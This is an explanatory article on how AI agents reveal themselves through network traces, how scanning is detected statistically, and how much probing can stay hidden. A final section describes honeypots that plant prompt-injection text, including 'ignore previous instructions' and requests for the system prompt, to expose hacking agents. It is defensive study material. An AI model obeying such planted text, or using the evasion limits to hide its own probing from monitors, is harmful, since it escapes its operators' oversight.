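# How AI agents reveal themselves when they search, scan and probe

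## What does an AI agent reveal when it looks for information?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. A chatbot without tools answers from what it learned in training, but an agent can also open web pages, fill in search boxes, query databases and sometimes test which services a machine offers. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes the current state of a page or system, reasons about the next step, acts through a tool and uses the result in its next decision. Whenever one of those actions reaches somebody else's computer, that computer can record it.

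Active information-gathering means learning about something by sending it a request. Passive gathering means only listening, or reading information that someone already holds. A probe is a request sent mainly to see how a system responds, and a trace is any record that a request leaves with someone other than its sender.

Gathering information can be passive from the target's point of view but not from that of the service that supplies it. MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues intruders' methods, reports that the hacking group APT41 studied its victims through a website similar to Shodan, a service that scans the internet and lets people search the results. The group's requests went to that website rather than to the victims, who therefore had no trace of them.

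### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent whether a nearby clinic treats a particular illness. The agent opens the clinic's website and types the illness into the site's search box.

The agent's machine first has to turn the clinic's web name into a numerical network address. It uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and sends its query to a server called a recursive resolver, usually run by an internet provider, an employer or a public service such as Google's. Unless the resolver has the answer stored, it queries a chain of other servers. According to Wicinski (2021), in *DNS Privacy Considerations*, the resolver receives both the name and the address of the machine that sent the query, while the servers further along typically receive only the resolver's address. A single page can also trigger dozens of extra lookups for embedded images and scripts.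 Almost all of this traffic was unencrypted when Wicinski wrote, though browsers and phones had begun to encrypt it. Before the agent contacts the clinic, whoever runs the resolver can already tell that a machine at a certain address is interested in it.

Next the agent's machine opens a connection, and its packets carry a return address. This address reveals different things depending on where the browser runs. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six web agents to decoy sites they had set up. Agents on the researchers' laptops arrived from the university's network, as the researchers themselves did. ChatGPT's agent, which runs in the cloud, always arrived through the infrastructure of Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic. Two other cloud agents each came from more than thirty networks, a pattern the researchers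 say matches commercial services that route traffic through home internet connections. The address may therefore lead to the user, a company's servers, or an unrelated household.

Before the two machines can encrypt anything, they have to agree on a method. Under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, the visitor's software opens with a message called the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods it supports in order of preference. Different programs send different lists, so the message works as a fingerprint that distinguishes one kind of visitor from others. A scheme called JA4 condenses it into a short code. Fayolle and colleagues counted 21 such codes across all the tools they tested. ChatGPT's agent had a code that no other tool shared. Claude's browser extension controls an ordinary copy of Chrome, and it produced the same codes as Chrome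 with a human at the keyboard. The fingerprint identifies the software, and occasionally the hardware. Kang and colleagues found that their six agents fell into two groups according to the order in which they listed encryption methods, and they suspect that the difference came from the machines running the browsers.

The visitor then sends its request with a set of headers, short fields that describe the visitor and what it will accept. The User-Agent header names the software. OpenAI uses the name ChatGPT-User when a person's question leads ChatGPT to visit a page, and Anthropic uses Claude-User in the same way. Anyone can forge these names, as the trade publication PPC Land notes, so both companies publish lists of network addresses that a site can check them against. A browser normally sends its user's preferred language, and *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) treats the absence of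 that header as a strong sign of automation. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, four of the six agents left it out of nearly every request. Other headers can disclose the page the visitor came from, or hold a cookie that links this visit to earlier ones.

A site's search box also commonly puts the search terms in the address of the results page, so the clinic's log now contains the name of the illness. If the agent had started at a search engine, the search company would have the terms too, and neither it nor the clinic would need fingerprinting to read them.

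Finally, as the agent sends more requests, the gaps between them form a pattern. Kang and colleagues ran each of their six agents thirty times through the same set of pages. ChatGPT's agent sent short bursts separated by long pauses. Claude and Gemini both kept a regular pace, but Claude was quick and Gemini was slow. AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, left the longest gaps between actions on a page, probably because it calls its language model before each one. The researchers caution that pacing may change with the task or the website, which makes it a less stable clue than the connection's fingerprint.

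### Who can see it

Five kinds of observer could see these traces. Encryption protects a message only between its two ends, so it greatly affects what one of these observers can see but has little effect on some of the others.

| Observer | What it can see when traffic is encrypted | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Target site | The whole request, including page address, search terms, headers and timing | The user's instruction to the agent; most of its visits elsewhere |
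| Intermediary service | For a resolver, the names looked up; for a service in front of a website, the whole request if it decrypts the connection | The user's instruction; sites that it does not serve |
| Network watcher | Network addresses, often the site's name, and the size and timing of packets | Page addresses, search terms and page content |
| Operator (whoever runs the agent) | The instruction and the agent's actions, if it keeps logs | What the other observers record or conclude |
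| Model provider | The instruction and whatever page content the agent sends to the model | Connection details, if the browser runs elsewhere |

Intermediaries that handle traffic for many websites can compare a visitor's behaviour across them. About 22.7% of websites used one such service, Cloudflare, in May 2026, according to a count that Fayolle and colleagues cite. An intermediary may also hold traces that the site never receives. In the same experiment, Cloudflare blocked 61 visits before they reached the researchers' servers. Cloudflare also classifies visitors, and its *Your site, your rules* distinguishes agents, which act in real time to do a job for somebody, from crawlers, which build search indexes or collect training data. Intermediaries that relay a connection without decrypting it can collect much less information.

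The network watcher might be an internet provider, the owner of a Wi-Fi network or a state agency. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), a standard published in March 2026, reduces what a watcher can see. It describes the site name in the opening message as perhaps the most sensitive item that the current version of TLS left readable. The standard puts the real name in an encrypted inner message and leaves an innocuous one outside. A watcher can still tell which hosting provider someone is connecting to, but the opening message no longer shows which of the provider's sites they want. Rescorla and colleagues note that an unencrypted name lookup still reveals the site, and so can a network address that only one site uses.

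Even when the name is hidden, the pattern of the traffic remains visible. A pattern of activity, such as its timing or sequence, is called a side channel when it discloses something that the content does not. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that an observer on the route can still see the size, direction and timing of packets, and how they bunch together. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that a system named AgentPrint used such data to identify which agent had produced a recording of encrypted traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866. (The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and wrong identifications.) An observer next to the user of a cloud agent sees the user's exchange with the agent company, but not the agent's visits to websites, which start from somewhere else.

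An operator who knows about an agent can watch it on the machine where it runs, before its traffic is encrypted. *Detecting Shadow AI* deals with employees who run agents without their employer's approval. On Windows machines, the logging tool Sysmon can record each program that starts, as well as each connection and name lookup and the program that made it. A company could then raise an alert when a program looks up the address of a language-model service and afterwards opens a command line. This kind of monitoring misses agents that run inside virtual machines or entirely in the cloud, and an employer may have fewer traces of such an agent than the websites it visited do.

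Kang and colleagues explain that an agent converts each page into a screenshot or a text version and feeds that to the model. A provider that hosts the model therefore receives the clinic's page along with the user's question. Encryption does not prevent this, because the provider is one of the two ends of the encrypted exchange. Agents that read a page's underlying code may also pass on text that a human visitor would not see on the screen. If the provider also hosts the browser, as Anthropic does for some tasks, it can see the connection to the site as well. No outside provider is involved when the operator runs an open-weight model on its own hardware.

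### Presence, identity and aim

A trace can reveal that an agent is present, who runs it, or what it wants, often one without the others. If the clinic receives a request with the name ChatGPT-User from one of OpenAI's published addresses, it can be confident that an OpenAI system sent the request, but it doesn't learn the name of the person who asked. The illness in the search log shows the aim of the search, but a patient could have typed the same words. An agent on a home computer reveals the household's network address, but the address alone doesn't show that software did the browsing.

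Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier that told their six agents apart, and distinguished them from humans and conventional crawlers, with 100% accuracy. They call this attribution, but investigators usually use that word to mean establishing who ran the agent. Knowing that a visitor was Skyvern, one of the six, doesn't show which Skyvern user ran it. The perfect score comes from one purpose-built website and one shared set of instructions, so it is an upper bound on the accuracy a busy commercial site could expect.

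An agent's aim tends to become clear over a series of requests. A clinic may receive only one enquiry, while the DNS resolver receives lookups for three clinics, a health insurer and an employment lawyer within ten minutes. The resolver's operator can then infer more about the aim than the clinic can, without reading a single page. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes a privacy attack that works this way, in which an observer infers the agent's hidden instruction from only the sequence of sites and the packet data.

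### Why asking gives the asker away

Radar operators have had this problem since the Second World War. A radar finds an aircraft by sending out a pulse and detecting its echo, and a receiver on the aircraft can pick up the pulse directly. The pulse spreads out as it travels, so its strength at distance *R* is proportional to 1/*R*². The echo spreads out again on the way back, so its strength at the radar is proportional to 1/*R*⁴. If the distance doubles, the aircraft receives a quarter of the signal it did before, while the radar receives a sixteenth of the echo.

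If both sides have equally good antennas, the radar's signal is stronger at the aircraft than its echo is back at the radar by a factor of 4π*R*²/σ, where *R* is the distance between them and σ measures, in square metres, how strongly the aircraft reflects. For σ = 1 m² and a distance of 10 kilometres, the factor is about 1.3 billion. A listener can therefore often detect a radar well before the radar detects the listener. This advantage is limited because the radar can be set to look for the exact form of its own pulse, and so can find a faint copy of it in noise, whereas the listener has to search for a signal it may never have received before.

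Compared with a radar pulse, a web request exposes its sender more in some ways and less in others. A request does not fade with distance. Any server that replies has received it, and the server's log may keep a copy long after a radar pulse would have vanished. But the request passes only through the machines on its route, whereas a radar pulse reaches everyone in the beam.

The larger difference is that an agent's requests arrive among many others. An aircrew has few innocent explanations for a radar that keeps pointing at them, but a website exists to receive requests and may get millions in a day. If an agent sends 40 requests to a site that receives two million, it accounts for one in 50,000. Knowing that a visitor is automated does little to narrow the search, because bots make up between 30% and 50% of web traffic, according to estimates cited by Fayolle and colleagues. The site almost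 certainly has a record of the agent's requests, but it is hard to recognise them. For scans, this is a statistical problem with its own literature.

### Reconnaissance and discovery

Security specialists use "reconnaissance" to mean gathering information about a target before or during an intrusion. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which sorts intruders' actions by purpose into fifteen "tactics", defines the term more narrowly. Its Reconnaissance tactic covers gathering information to plan an operation, chiefly before entry. Its Discovery tactic covers what an intruder does to learn about the system once inside, such as listing files and accounts, finding other machines and checking which security software is running.

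The same action can fall under either heading. A port scan sends requests to many of a machine's numbered entry points to learn which of them answer. It counts as active scanning, which belongs to Reconnaissance, when the intruder runs it from outside, and as Network Service Discovery when the intruder runs it from a computer they already control. Both tactics also include passive methods, such as buying data about a company before breaking in or listening to traffic on its internal network afterwards.

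Breaking into a system changes who can notice an agent's search for information. Before the break-in, the search leaves traces in the target's outward-facing logs and with third parties such as search engines and domain registries. Afterward, the traces are mostly on the victim's own machines. They aren't necessarily easier to spot there, because intruders often use the tools that come with the operating system, which administrators also run every day.

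The catalogue assumes an adversary, but its Reconnaissance list includes ordinary actions such as reading a company's website, searching for employees' names and using a search engine. An agent preparing a sales call or a newspaper article does all of this, and the company's server would log the same requests from it as from an adversary. MITRE also lists Stealth as a tactic, in which the adversary tries to conceal its actions, ["appearing as normal behavior"](). An agent can go unnoticed without trying to, because its requests look like everyone else's, so it makes sense to measure stealth as an ability, separately from any intention to hide.

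## How is scanning detected, and what are the statistical limits?

A scanner contacts many addresses to find out which machines exist and what services they offer. Many of its attempts fail because the machine or service isn't there, and most fail if it picks addresses at random. By contrast, a patient who looks up a clinic's website reaches a working server almost every time.

The first detectors ignored this difference and only counted contacts. The Network Security Monitor, a program from 1990, flagged any source that connected to more than 15 destinations within a set period. Jung, Paxson and colleagues explain in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004) that such rules miss slow scanners. They can also flag web crawlers and proxies (machines that pass on traffic for many users), which contact a lot of servers for ordinary reasons.

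Jung and colleagues studied 24-hour connection logs from two research institutes in Berkeley, California. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL), only 5,906 of 131,836 addresses had an active machine, so a random guess would fail more than 95% of the time. At the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), 217 of 512 addresses were active. For each outside machine not already known to be hostile, the researchers calculated what share of the local machines it contacted had failed to accept the connection. Nearly every outside machine failed either always or never, which split them into two groups. The number of failures separated these groups much less clearly, because some scanners try thousands of addresses and others only a few.

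### The sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to decide between two explanations without fixing the number of observations in advance. In his method, sequential hypothesis testing, an analyst updates the evidence after each observation and stops as soon as it is strong enough. Jung and colleagues applied it to an outside machine's first contact with each local address.

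They assumed that 80% of a harmless visitor's first contacts succeed, but only 20% of a scanner's. A failure therefore has a probability of 0.8 if the visitor is a scanner and 0.2 if it is harmless, which makes it four times as likely to come from a scanner. A success is four times as likely to come from a harmless visitor. The test keeps a running score called the likelihood ratio, which starts at 1:

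likelihood ratio = P(outcomes so far | scanner) / P(outcomes so far | harmless)

Each failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4. The stopping points depend on how many errors the site's operator will accept. Jung and colleagues wanted to detect at least 99% of scanners and flag no more than 1% of harmless visitors. Wald's approximation then gives an upper threshold of 0.99/0.01 = 99 and a lower one of 0.01/0.99 = 1/99. Three failures in a row bring the ratio only to 64, but a fourth brings it to 256, and the test flags the visitor as a scanner. Four successes in a row clear the visitor. After a mixed run, such as two failures and two successes, the ratio is back at 1 and the test continues.

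Detection takes more contacts when the two kinds of visitor behave more alike. On a logarithmic scale, each contact by a scanner raises the score by an average of 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.83, and the score has to reach ln 99, or about 4.6. Jung and colleagues calculated that this takes an average of 5.4 contacts, allowing for the few scanners that the test wrongly clears. If 40% of scanners' contacts succeeded, the average would be 11.8.

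They then ran the test on logs from both institutes and compared it with two intrusion-detection programs, Bro and Snort. The institutes had configured Bro to flag a source after it contacted 20 different addresses, counting only failed contacts for common services. Snort flagged a source that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds.

| Site and detector | Share of flagged machines that were scanners | Share of scanners flagged | Average addresses contacted before the flag |
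|---|---|---|---|
| LBL, sequential test | 96.3% | 96.0% | 4.1 |
| LBL, Bro | 100% | 15.0% | 21.4 |
| LBL, Snort | 61.5% | 12.6% | 14.1 |
| ICSI, sequential test | 100% | 99.2% | 4.1 |
| ICSI, Bro | 100% | 2.9% | 36.9 |
| ICSI, Snort | 100% | 2.9% | 6.0 |

The third column makes the sequential test look better than it is. Nobody had an independent list of all the scanners, so the researchers added to Bro's list any machine that failed in more than 80% of its contacts. The sequential test also looks for failed contacts, and the researchers admit that their argument is "nearly circular". At LBL, 692 of the 813 scanners in the comparison were labelled this way. The other 121 are better evidence, because Bro had identified them by a different rule. The sequential test flagged all of them after an average of 4.0 addresses, while Bro needed 21.4 and Snort found 63.

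The test also cannot classify visitors who make fewer than four contacts. LBL's logs contained 54,921 machines with a suspicious share of failures, but only 692 of them had contacted four or more addresses. Many of the rest may have been scanning the whole internet and contacted LBL only once or twice.

At LBL the test wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless machines, or 1.2%, close to the 1% it was designed for. Three were answering connections that LBL's own machines had started, and one seemed to be a mail server with an out-of-date mailing list. The other 29 were web crawlers and proxies. Jung and colleagues found these hard to deal with, since a crawler does scan the site and a proxy may carry both legitimate and malicious traffic. They suggested requiring stronger evidence of scanning before blocking such machines, or lifting the block after a while. They thought each site should decide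 whether a search engine's scanning is harmless.

Faster detection was useful to LBL, which automatically blocked the scanners that Bro reported. When the blocking failed, an attacker usually broke into an LBL machine within hours, compared with days or weeks when the blocking worked. But the sequential test detected nearly 14,000 scanning machines in one day of LBL's traffic, while Bro detected 122. LBL couldn't block thousands of addresses a day, so somebody would still have had to decide which scanners mattered.

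Later researchers adapted the method to other conditions. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, reconsidered it for networks where machines and services come and go, so a harmless visitor may fail to connect because a machine has gone. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, applied sequential testing to how quickly a machine contacts new destinations. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, often contact new destinations unusually fast.

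### Network telescopes

An institution can also watch for scanning with a network telescope, a block of unused internet addresses that receives little or no legitimate traffic. Almost anything that arrives there is a mistake or a sign of trouble elsewhere, such as a scan or a worm searching for machines to infect.

If the telescope covers a fraction *f* of all addresses, a probe sent to a random address misses it with probability 1 − *f*. All of *n* independent probes miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance that the telescope records at least one is

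1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, use this formula to work out what telescopes of different sizes can detect. A large telescope that covers 1/256 of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) has a 4% chance of recording at least one of 10 random probes, and a 98% chance of recording at least one of 1,000. Small telescopes need far longer to record a probe. The next table is for a machine that sends ten random probes a second.

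| Addresses in the telescope | Average wait for the first probe | Wait for a 95% chance of a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million (1/256 of the total) | 25.6 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| 65,536 | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 256 | 19.4 days | 58.2 days |
| 1 | over 13 years | over 40 years |

One packet is weak evidence of scanning, because corrupted data and misconfigured machines also send packets to unused addresses. An analyst may want to see a hundred from the same source. Moore and colleagues calculated that if a machine sends 500 packets a second to random addresses for one minute, the largest telescope in the table has a 95% chance of receiving at least a hundred of them. The telescope with 65,536 addresses has only a 37% chance of receiving any.

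Telescopes are becoming harder to maintain because unused IPv4 addresses are scarce. In *Through a Smaller Lens*, Degen, Kempen and colleagues repeated an influential study from ten years earlier to examine how the loss of address space affects what researchers can learn. According to the formula, if a telescope loses half of its addresses, the average wait for a first probe roughly doubles.

All these figures assume that the sender picks its targets at random from the whole address range. A telescope at a university will never detect someone who scans only a single company's network. A company can use the same principle on its own network by setting up a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users. Researchers have recently built honeypots designed to detect AI agents.

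### The base rate

Telescopes and honeypots work well because they receive so little harmless traffic. On a working system, harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it rarely makes mistakes. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) showed how severe this problem is.

He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. The base rate, meaning the share of all events that are of the kind being looked for, is then 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. Now give the office a detector that catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. (The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags.) For every 100,000 events it will raise two true alarms and about one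 false one, so an alarm is right only two times in three. In general, by Bayes' theorem,

P(intrusion | alarm) = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *a*)

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of intrusions that the detector catches and *a* its false alarm rate. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, the result drops from about 67% to 58%. If it catches all of them but its false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, the result drops to about 2%. When intrusions are this rare, the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness much more than the share of intrusions it catches.

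Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he relied on research from power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half of its alarms were false. His office network is invented, and different assumptions about the number of intrusions would change the percentages, but the assumptions would have to change enormously to remove the problem. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would write more records without a proportional increase in intrusions.

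At LBL, the sequential test flagged 1.2% of harmless machines, over a thousand times his figure of 1 in 100,000, yet 99.8% of its alarms were correct when the researchers included worms and other known hostile traffic. This is consistent with his argument because scanning was common there. Of the outside machines that contacted at least four addresses, about 83% were hostile by the researchers' labels. If only 2 in 100,000 had been hostile, the same test would have been right in about one alarm out of 600.

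The likelihood ratio has to be multiplied by the odds, before the first contact, that the visitor was a scanner, so a ratio of 99 doesn't by itself mean odds of 99 to 1. If the initial odds were 1 to 50,000, four failures in a row would raise them only to about 1 to 195, and the visitor would still almost certainly be harmless. The odds would pass 99 to 1 after twelve straight failures, assuming the failures are independent. When scanners are rare, a site has to either watch longer or accept that most of its alarms will be false.

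The agent in the earlier example sent 40 of a website's two million requests, which is also 2 in 100,000. Suppose the site judges each request separately, with a detector that catches all of the agent's requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag the agent's 40 requests along with about 2,000 from other visitors.

### How much can hide in noise

Engineers have worked out how much radio activity can stay hidden, however good the detector. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender who wants to reach a recipient without a watcher noticing the transmission. Both the recipient and the watcher receive the signal mixed with random noise.

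The watcher can raise a false alarm, with probability α, or miss a transmission, with probability β. A watcher who ignores the evidence gets α + β = 1, for example by always raising the alarm (α = 1, β = 0). Bash, Goeckel and Towsley count a transmission as hidden if even the best possible test leaves α + β close to 1. They proved the square-root law, under which the sender can deliver a number of hidden bits proportional to √*n* over *n* uses of the channel, but no more. If the sender attempts more than that as *n* grows, either the watcher becomes almost certain to notice or the recipient can no longer read the message reliably.

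If random noise has an average power of σ² in each observation, the total over *n* observations is about *n*σ², and it varies by an amount proportional to σ²√*n*. To stay hidden, a signal must add less than that variation to the total.

The proof uses relative entropy, a measure of how easy it is to tell two probability distributions apart. If the sender adds a small power *P*, each observation contributes about *P*²/4σ⁴ to this measure, so *n* observations contribute about *nP*²/4σ⁴. To keep this sum constant as *n* grows, *P* has to shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the total power sent, *nP*, grows only as √*n*.

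The same reasoning applies to traffic counts. Suppose a website receives an average of a million unrelated requests a day, so that the daily count typically varies by about 1,000. An extra 500 requests a day would be hard to see in one day's total. Over a hundred days, the extra requests would add up to 50,000, while the typical variation in the total would be only 10,000. Real traffic also rises and falls with weekends, news and advertising, and the site's operator would need to know its normal average to within a small fraction of a percent.

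*Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the square-root law for network traffic. In a stream of *N* ordinary packets, someone can insert a number of extra packets proportional to √*N* without detection. If they insert substantially more, a watcher who counts packets will notice. The watcher in this model knows the statistical pattern of the normal traffic but sees only the timing of packets, not who sent them.

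These results concern sending messages, but similar limits apply to taking measurements, which is closer to reconnaissance. According to *Fundamental limits of quantum-secure covert optical sensing* (2017), when someone measures an object with light, the mean squared error can't fall faster than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of readings, without an adversary detecting the probe. In an ordinary measurement that averages independent readings, the error falls as 1/*n*. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many readings if the probe must stay hidden, rather than twice as many.

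*Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (Lo and Bloch, 2026) studies someone who probes a system to learn as soon as possible that its state has changed, while an adversary looks for the probes. The average delay grows as the prober requires more certainty before declaring a change. Hidden probing can shorten the delay, but only by an amount that grows as the square root of the delay.

These results depend on what the watcher knows. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) reports that hidden communication is impossible if the watcher receives the signal without noise. A watcher who doesn't know when a transmission might take place has a harder task, because they have to monitor a longer period. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026), the watcher subtracts all the public traffic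 it can account for before looking for a hidden signal. The relevant noise is then what remains, which is the receiver's own noise plus the error in the subtraction. By analogy, a website that can recognise its regular customers and the main search engines has less unexplained traffic in which anything could hide. The 2026 result covers only cases where the watcher knows how variable the remaining noise is.

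### When the visitor knows where to look

An AI agent that opens search results, follows links and types queries doesn't fit several of these assumptions, which makes it harder to detect than a scanner in some ways and easier in others.

A search engine gives the agent the addresses of pages that nearly always exist. If the agent's contacts succeed as often as an ordinary visitor's, the sequential test will correctly classify it as not scanning after a few pages. A network telescope will not record it either, because no search result leads to an unused address, and the formula for telescopes applies only to random targets. These methods become useful again when an agent has to guess where to connect. If it has entered a company's network and is testing which machines offer which services, its connections will often fail, much as those of the 2004 scanners did.

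The square-root law assumes that the adversary sees a noisy total, but a web server receives each request intact. Lo and Bloch have to assume that the adversary's view of a probe can "hide as noise" among the views that innocent activity produces. Without that condition, the adversary can detect probing with certainty. Some agents' requests don't meet the condition. For example, a single ChatGPT-User request from one of OpenAI's published addresses reveals the agent, however much other traffic there is.

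Lo and Bloch also assume that the innocent action yields no information, so the prober has to do something suspicious to learn anything. This assumption fails on a public website, this time in the prober's favor, because reading a page is both the innocent action and the way to get the information. An agent can learn what a company sells, where its offices are and who runs it from requests that thousands of customers also make. The square-root law doesn't limit this kind of reading, though an agent that reads every page on the site may stand out by the number of requests it makes.

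It is also hard to tell which requests come from the same visitor. Jung and colleagues treated each network address as one visitor and did not try to detect scans spread over several addresses. If a cloud agent arrives from dozens of networks, as two did in the decoy experiment, a detector that scores each address separately will split the evidence. If an agent shares its addresses with others, one score might combine requests from many unrelated users. The proxies at LBL produced false alarms for much the same reason.

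Axelsson's calculation applies unchanged to AI agents because it assumes nothing about how the visitor behaves. It does require deciding which events to detect. If a site wants to find any automated visitor, the base rate may be 30% or more, and a moderately accurate detector is enough. If it wants to find only the few agents preparing an intrusion, the base rate could be as low as in Axelsson's office network.

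The sequential test can also use clues other than failed connections, provided that agents and other visitors show them at different rates, but weak clues make it slow. Suppose, for illustration, that an unusually short pause precedes 60% of an agent's requests and 50% of other visitors' requests. Each short pause would multiply the likelihood ratio by 1.2 and each longer one by 0.8. With the same thresholds as before, the test would need an average of about 220 requests to recognise an agent, compared with 5.4 contacts for a scanner. An agent that sent only 40 requests would usually finish before the test identified it. The calculation also assumes that each request provides independent evidence, which would be wrong for many of the clues in a web log. Software that leaves out the language header once will probably leave it out every time, so forty such requests provide little more evidence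 than the first.

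## Can a website or server tell that its visitor is an AI agent?

Identifying an agent from weak clues can take hundreds of requests. Server operators can instead look for behaviour that few other visitors show. They can also plant text that only a language model is likely to act on, and see what the visitor does next.

A server can look for signs of an AI agent in how fast a visitor replies, whether it changes tools when one fails, and whether its next step depends on what a page says. A fast reply suggests that the visitor isn't a person, who would need several seconds to read a response and type an answer, but an ordinary script is often faster than an agent. Changing tools or following up a detail in the text suggests that the visitor isn't a simple script, which repeats the same steps whatever it receives, but people often do both. A visitor that adapts sensibly within a second or two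 is probably an agent. Even then, its behaviour doesn't show who runs it or whether they mean harm.

Planted text usually relies on prompt injection, which means putting instructions in material that a language model will read, in the hope that the model follows them. A script that searches a response for a version number will ignore a sentence asking it to name a colour, and so will most people. A reaction can therefore be strong evidence that a language model is reading the server's output. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of agents react and only one in a million other visitors does. A reaction then multiplies the odds that the visitor is an agent by 400,000, so odds of 1 to 50,000 become 8 to 1. The lack of a reaction multiplies the original odds by about 0.6, which is only weak evidence against an agent, because most agents would not have reacted either.

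### Palisade's honeypot

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025), a study from the nonprofit Palisade Research, used both kinds of evidence to look for AI agents among attackers on the open internet. Its honeypot imitates a poorly protected server that accepts logins through Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for typing commands on a remote machine. Reworr and Volkov adapted an existing decoy program, Cowrie, making it more convincing by giving it a vulnerable version of SSH and changing its default accounts and responses. To attract attackers, they used domain names that suggested government or defence systems, listed the decoys on Shodan and a similar search engine for internet-connected devices, and spread them over ten addresses in several countries.

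Reworr and Volkov planted instructions in the greeting that appears when someone connects, in the output of common commands and in some of the files. An attacker who runs one of these commands gets plausible output with an extra instruction in it.

The first stage of the test checks whether the visitor does what the planted text asks, which requires understanding a sentence. If it does, another planted text asks for the visitor's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. A full answer would reveal the agent's aim as well as its presence. The second stage measures response time. The test classifies a visitor that passes the first stage as a potential AI agent, and one that also replies quickly as a confirmed agent.

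Before the launch, the researchers tried the test on hacking agents they had built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Planted text that told the model to ignore its previous instructions worked 82% of the time on one agent design and 6% on another. When the text presented the request as an important message, it worked every time on both designs. Asking for the system prompt worked in only 40% of attempts. The agents' median response time was 1.06 seconds, and they typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Automated attackers on the live honeypot were faster, averaging 0.67 seconds, so speed alone would not have separated agents from scripts.

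In about three months the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions, of which eight seemed to involve an AI agent. In one of these, the visitor had a median response time of 1.72 seconds, at the edge of the laboratory range, and obeyed one planted instruction but didn't reveal its system prompt. In another session the visitor also reacted to the planted text, but the median response time was over four seconds and there were often pauses of more than ten. Reworr and Volkov think a person probably typed those commands and happened to comply, though they can't rule out a slow agent.

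A June 2026 copy of the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed higher totals of 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. These totals probably date from December 2025, which the dashboard still labelled as the month in progress. The 14 are attempts rather than separate attackers. They came from seven addresses, three of which produced ten of the attempts. The confirmed agents came from one address each in Hong Kong, Poland and Singapore.

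### What the low count shows

Fourteen attempts in 16.6 million is about one in 1.2 million. This understates the share of attackers who used agents, because a single attacker can make a huge number of attempts. The busiest address on the dashboard made 156,368.

With so many interactions, wrongly flagging even one in a million would produce about 17 false detections, more than the 14 that Palisade found. The planted text's real false alarm rate is probably much lower, since a script is very unlikely to answer a question by accident. But a few curious people could account for several of the 14, and the slow session may well be one of those, so the three confirmed cases are better evidence.

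The count also leaves out agents that ignored the planted text. If the test catches one in ten agents, the 14 it detected imply about 140 agent attempts. Even if it catches only one in a hundred, there would have been about 1,400, still fewer than one in 10,000 interactions. Agents that react even occasionally were therefore rare on this honeypot. But the test can't detect agents that never react, so any number of them could have visited.

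The first 8.1 million interactions produced eight potential agents and the next 8.5 million produced six. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but they don't suggest a sharp rise during 2025. Either few agents came or newer agents reacted less often than the GPT-4o prototypes, and the dashboard's totals don't show which. Reworr and Volkov also note that their decoys covered only a small part of the internet. Attackers with more valuable targets may never try a publicly listed SSH server.

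### Decoys designed for language models

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes defences meant to stop AI agents that hack, as well as detect them. The defences exploit weaknesses of language models, such as biases, limited memory and the way models split text into small units. Some hide real machines and data behind misleading information. Others use honey-tokens, pieces of false data, such as a fake password, that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The paper's honey-tokens appeal to language models in particular, so an attempt to use one exposes the agent. Other defences trap an agent in a loop or induce it to run the defender's code, which could give the defender access to the attacker's systems.

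The paper describes six strategies and 15 techniques. Most of them don't need prompt injection, so they could still work on a model that has learned to ignore planted instructions. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested the defences on 11 practice machines of the kind used in hacking contests, and the defences protected all of them. They also released a tool, CHeaT, that inserts the traps and false data automatically.

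Their 100% success rate measures protection, not how often the same techniques would flag a harmless visitor. Such false alarms matter little on a honeypot but a good deal on a working website. A shopping assistant and a hacking agent may use the same language model and so share its weaknesses.

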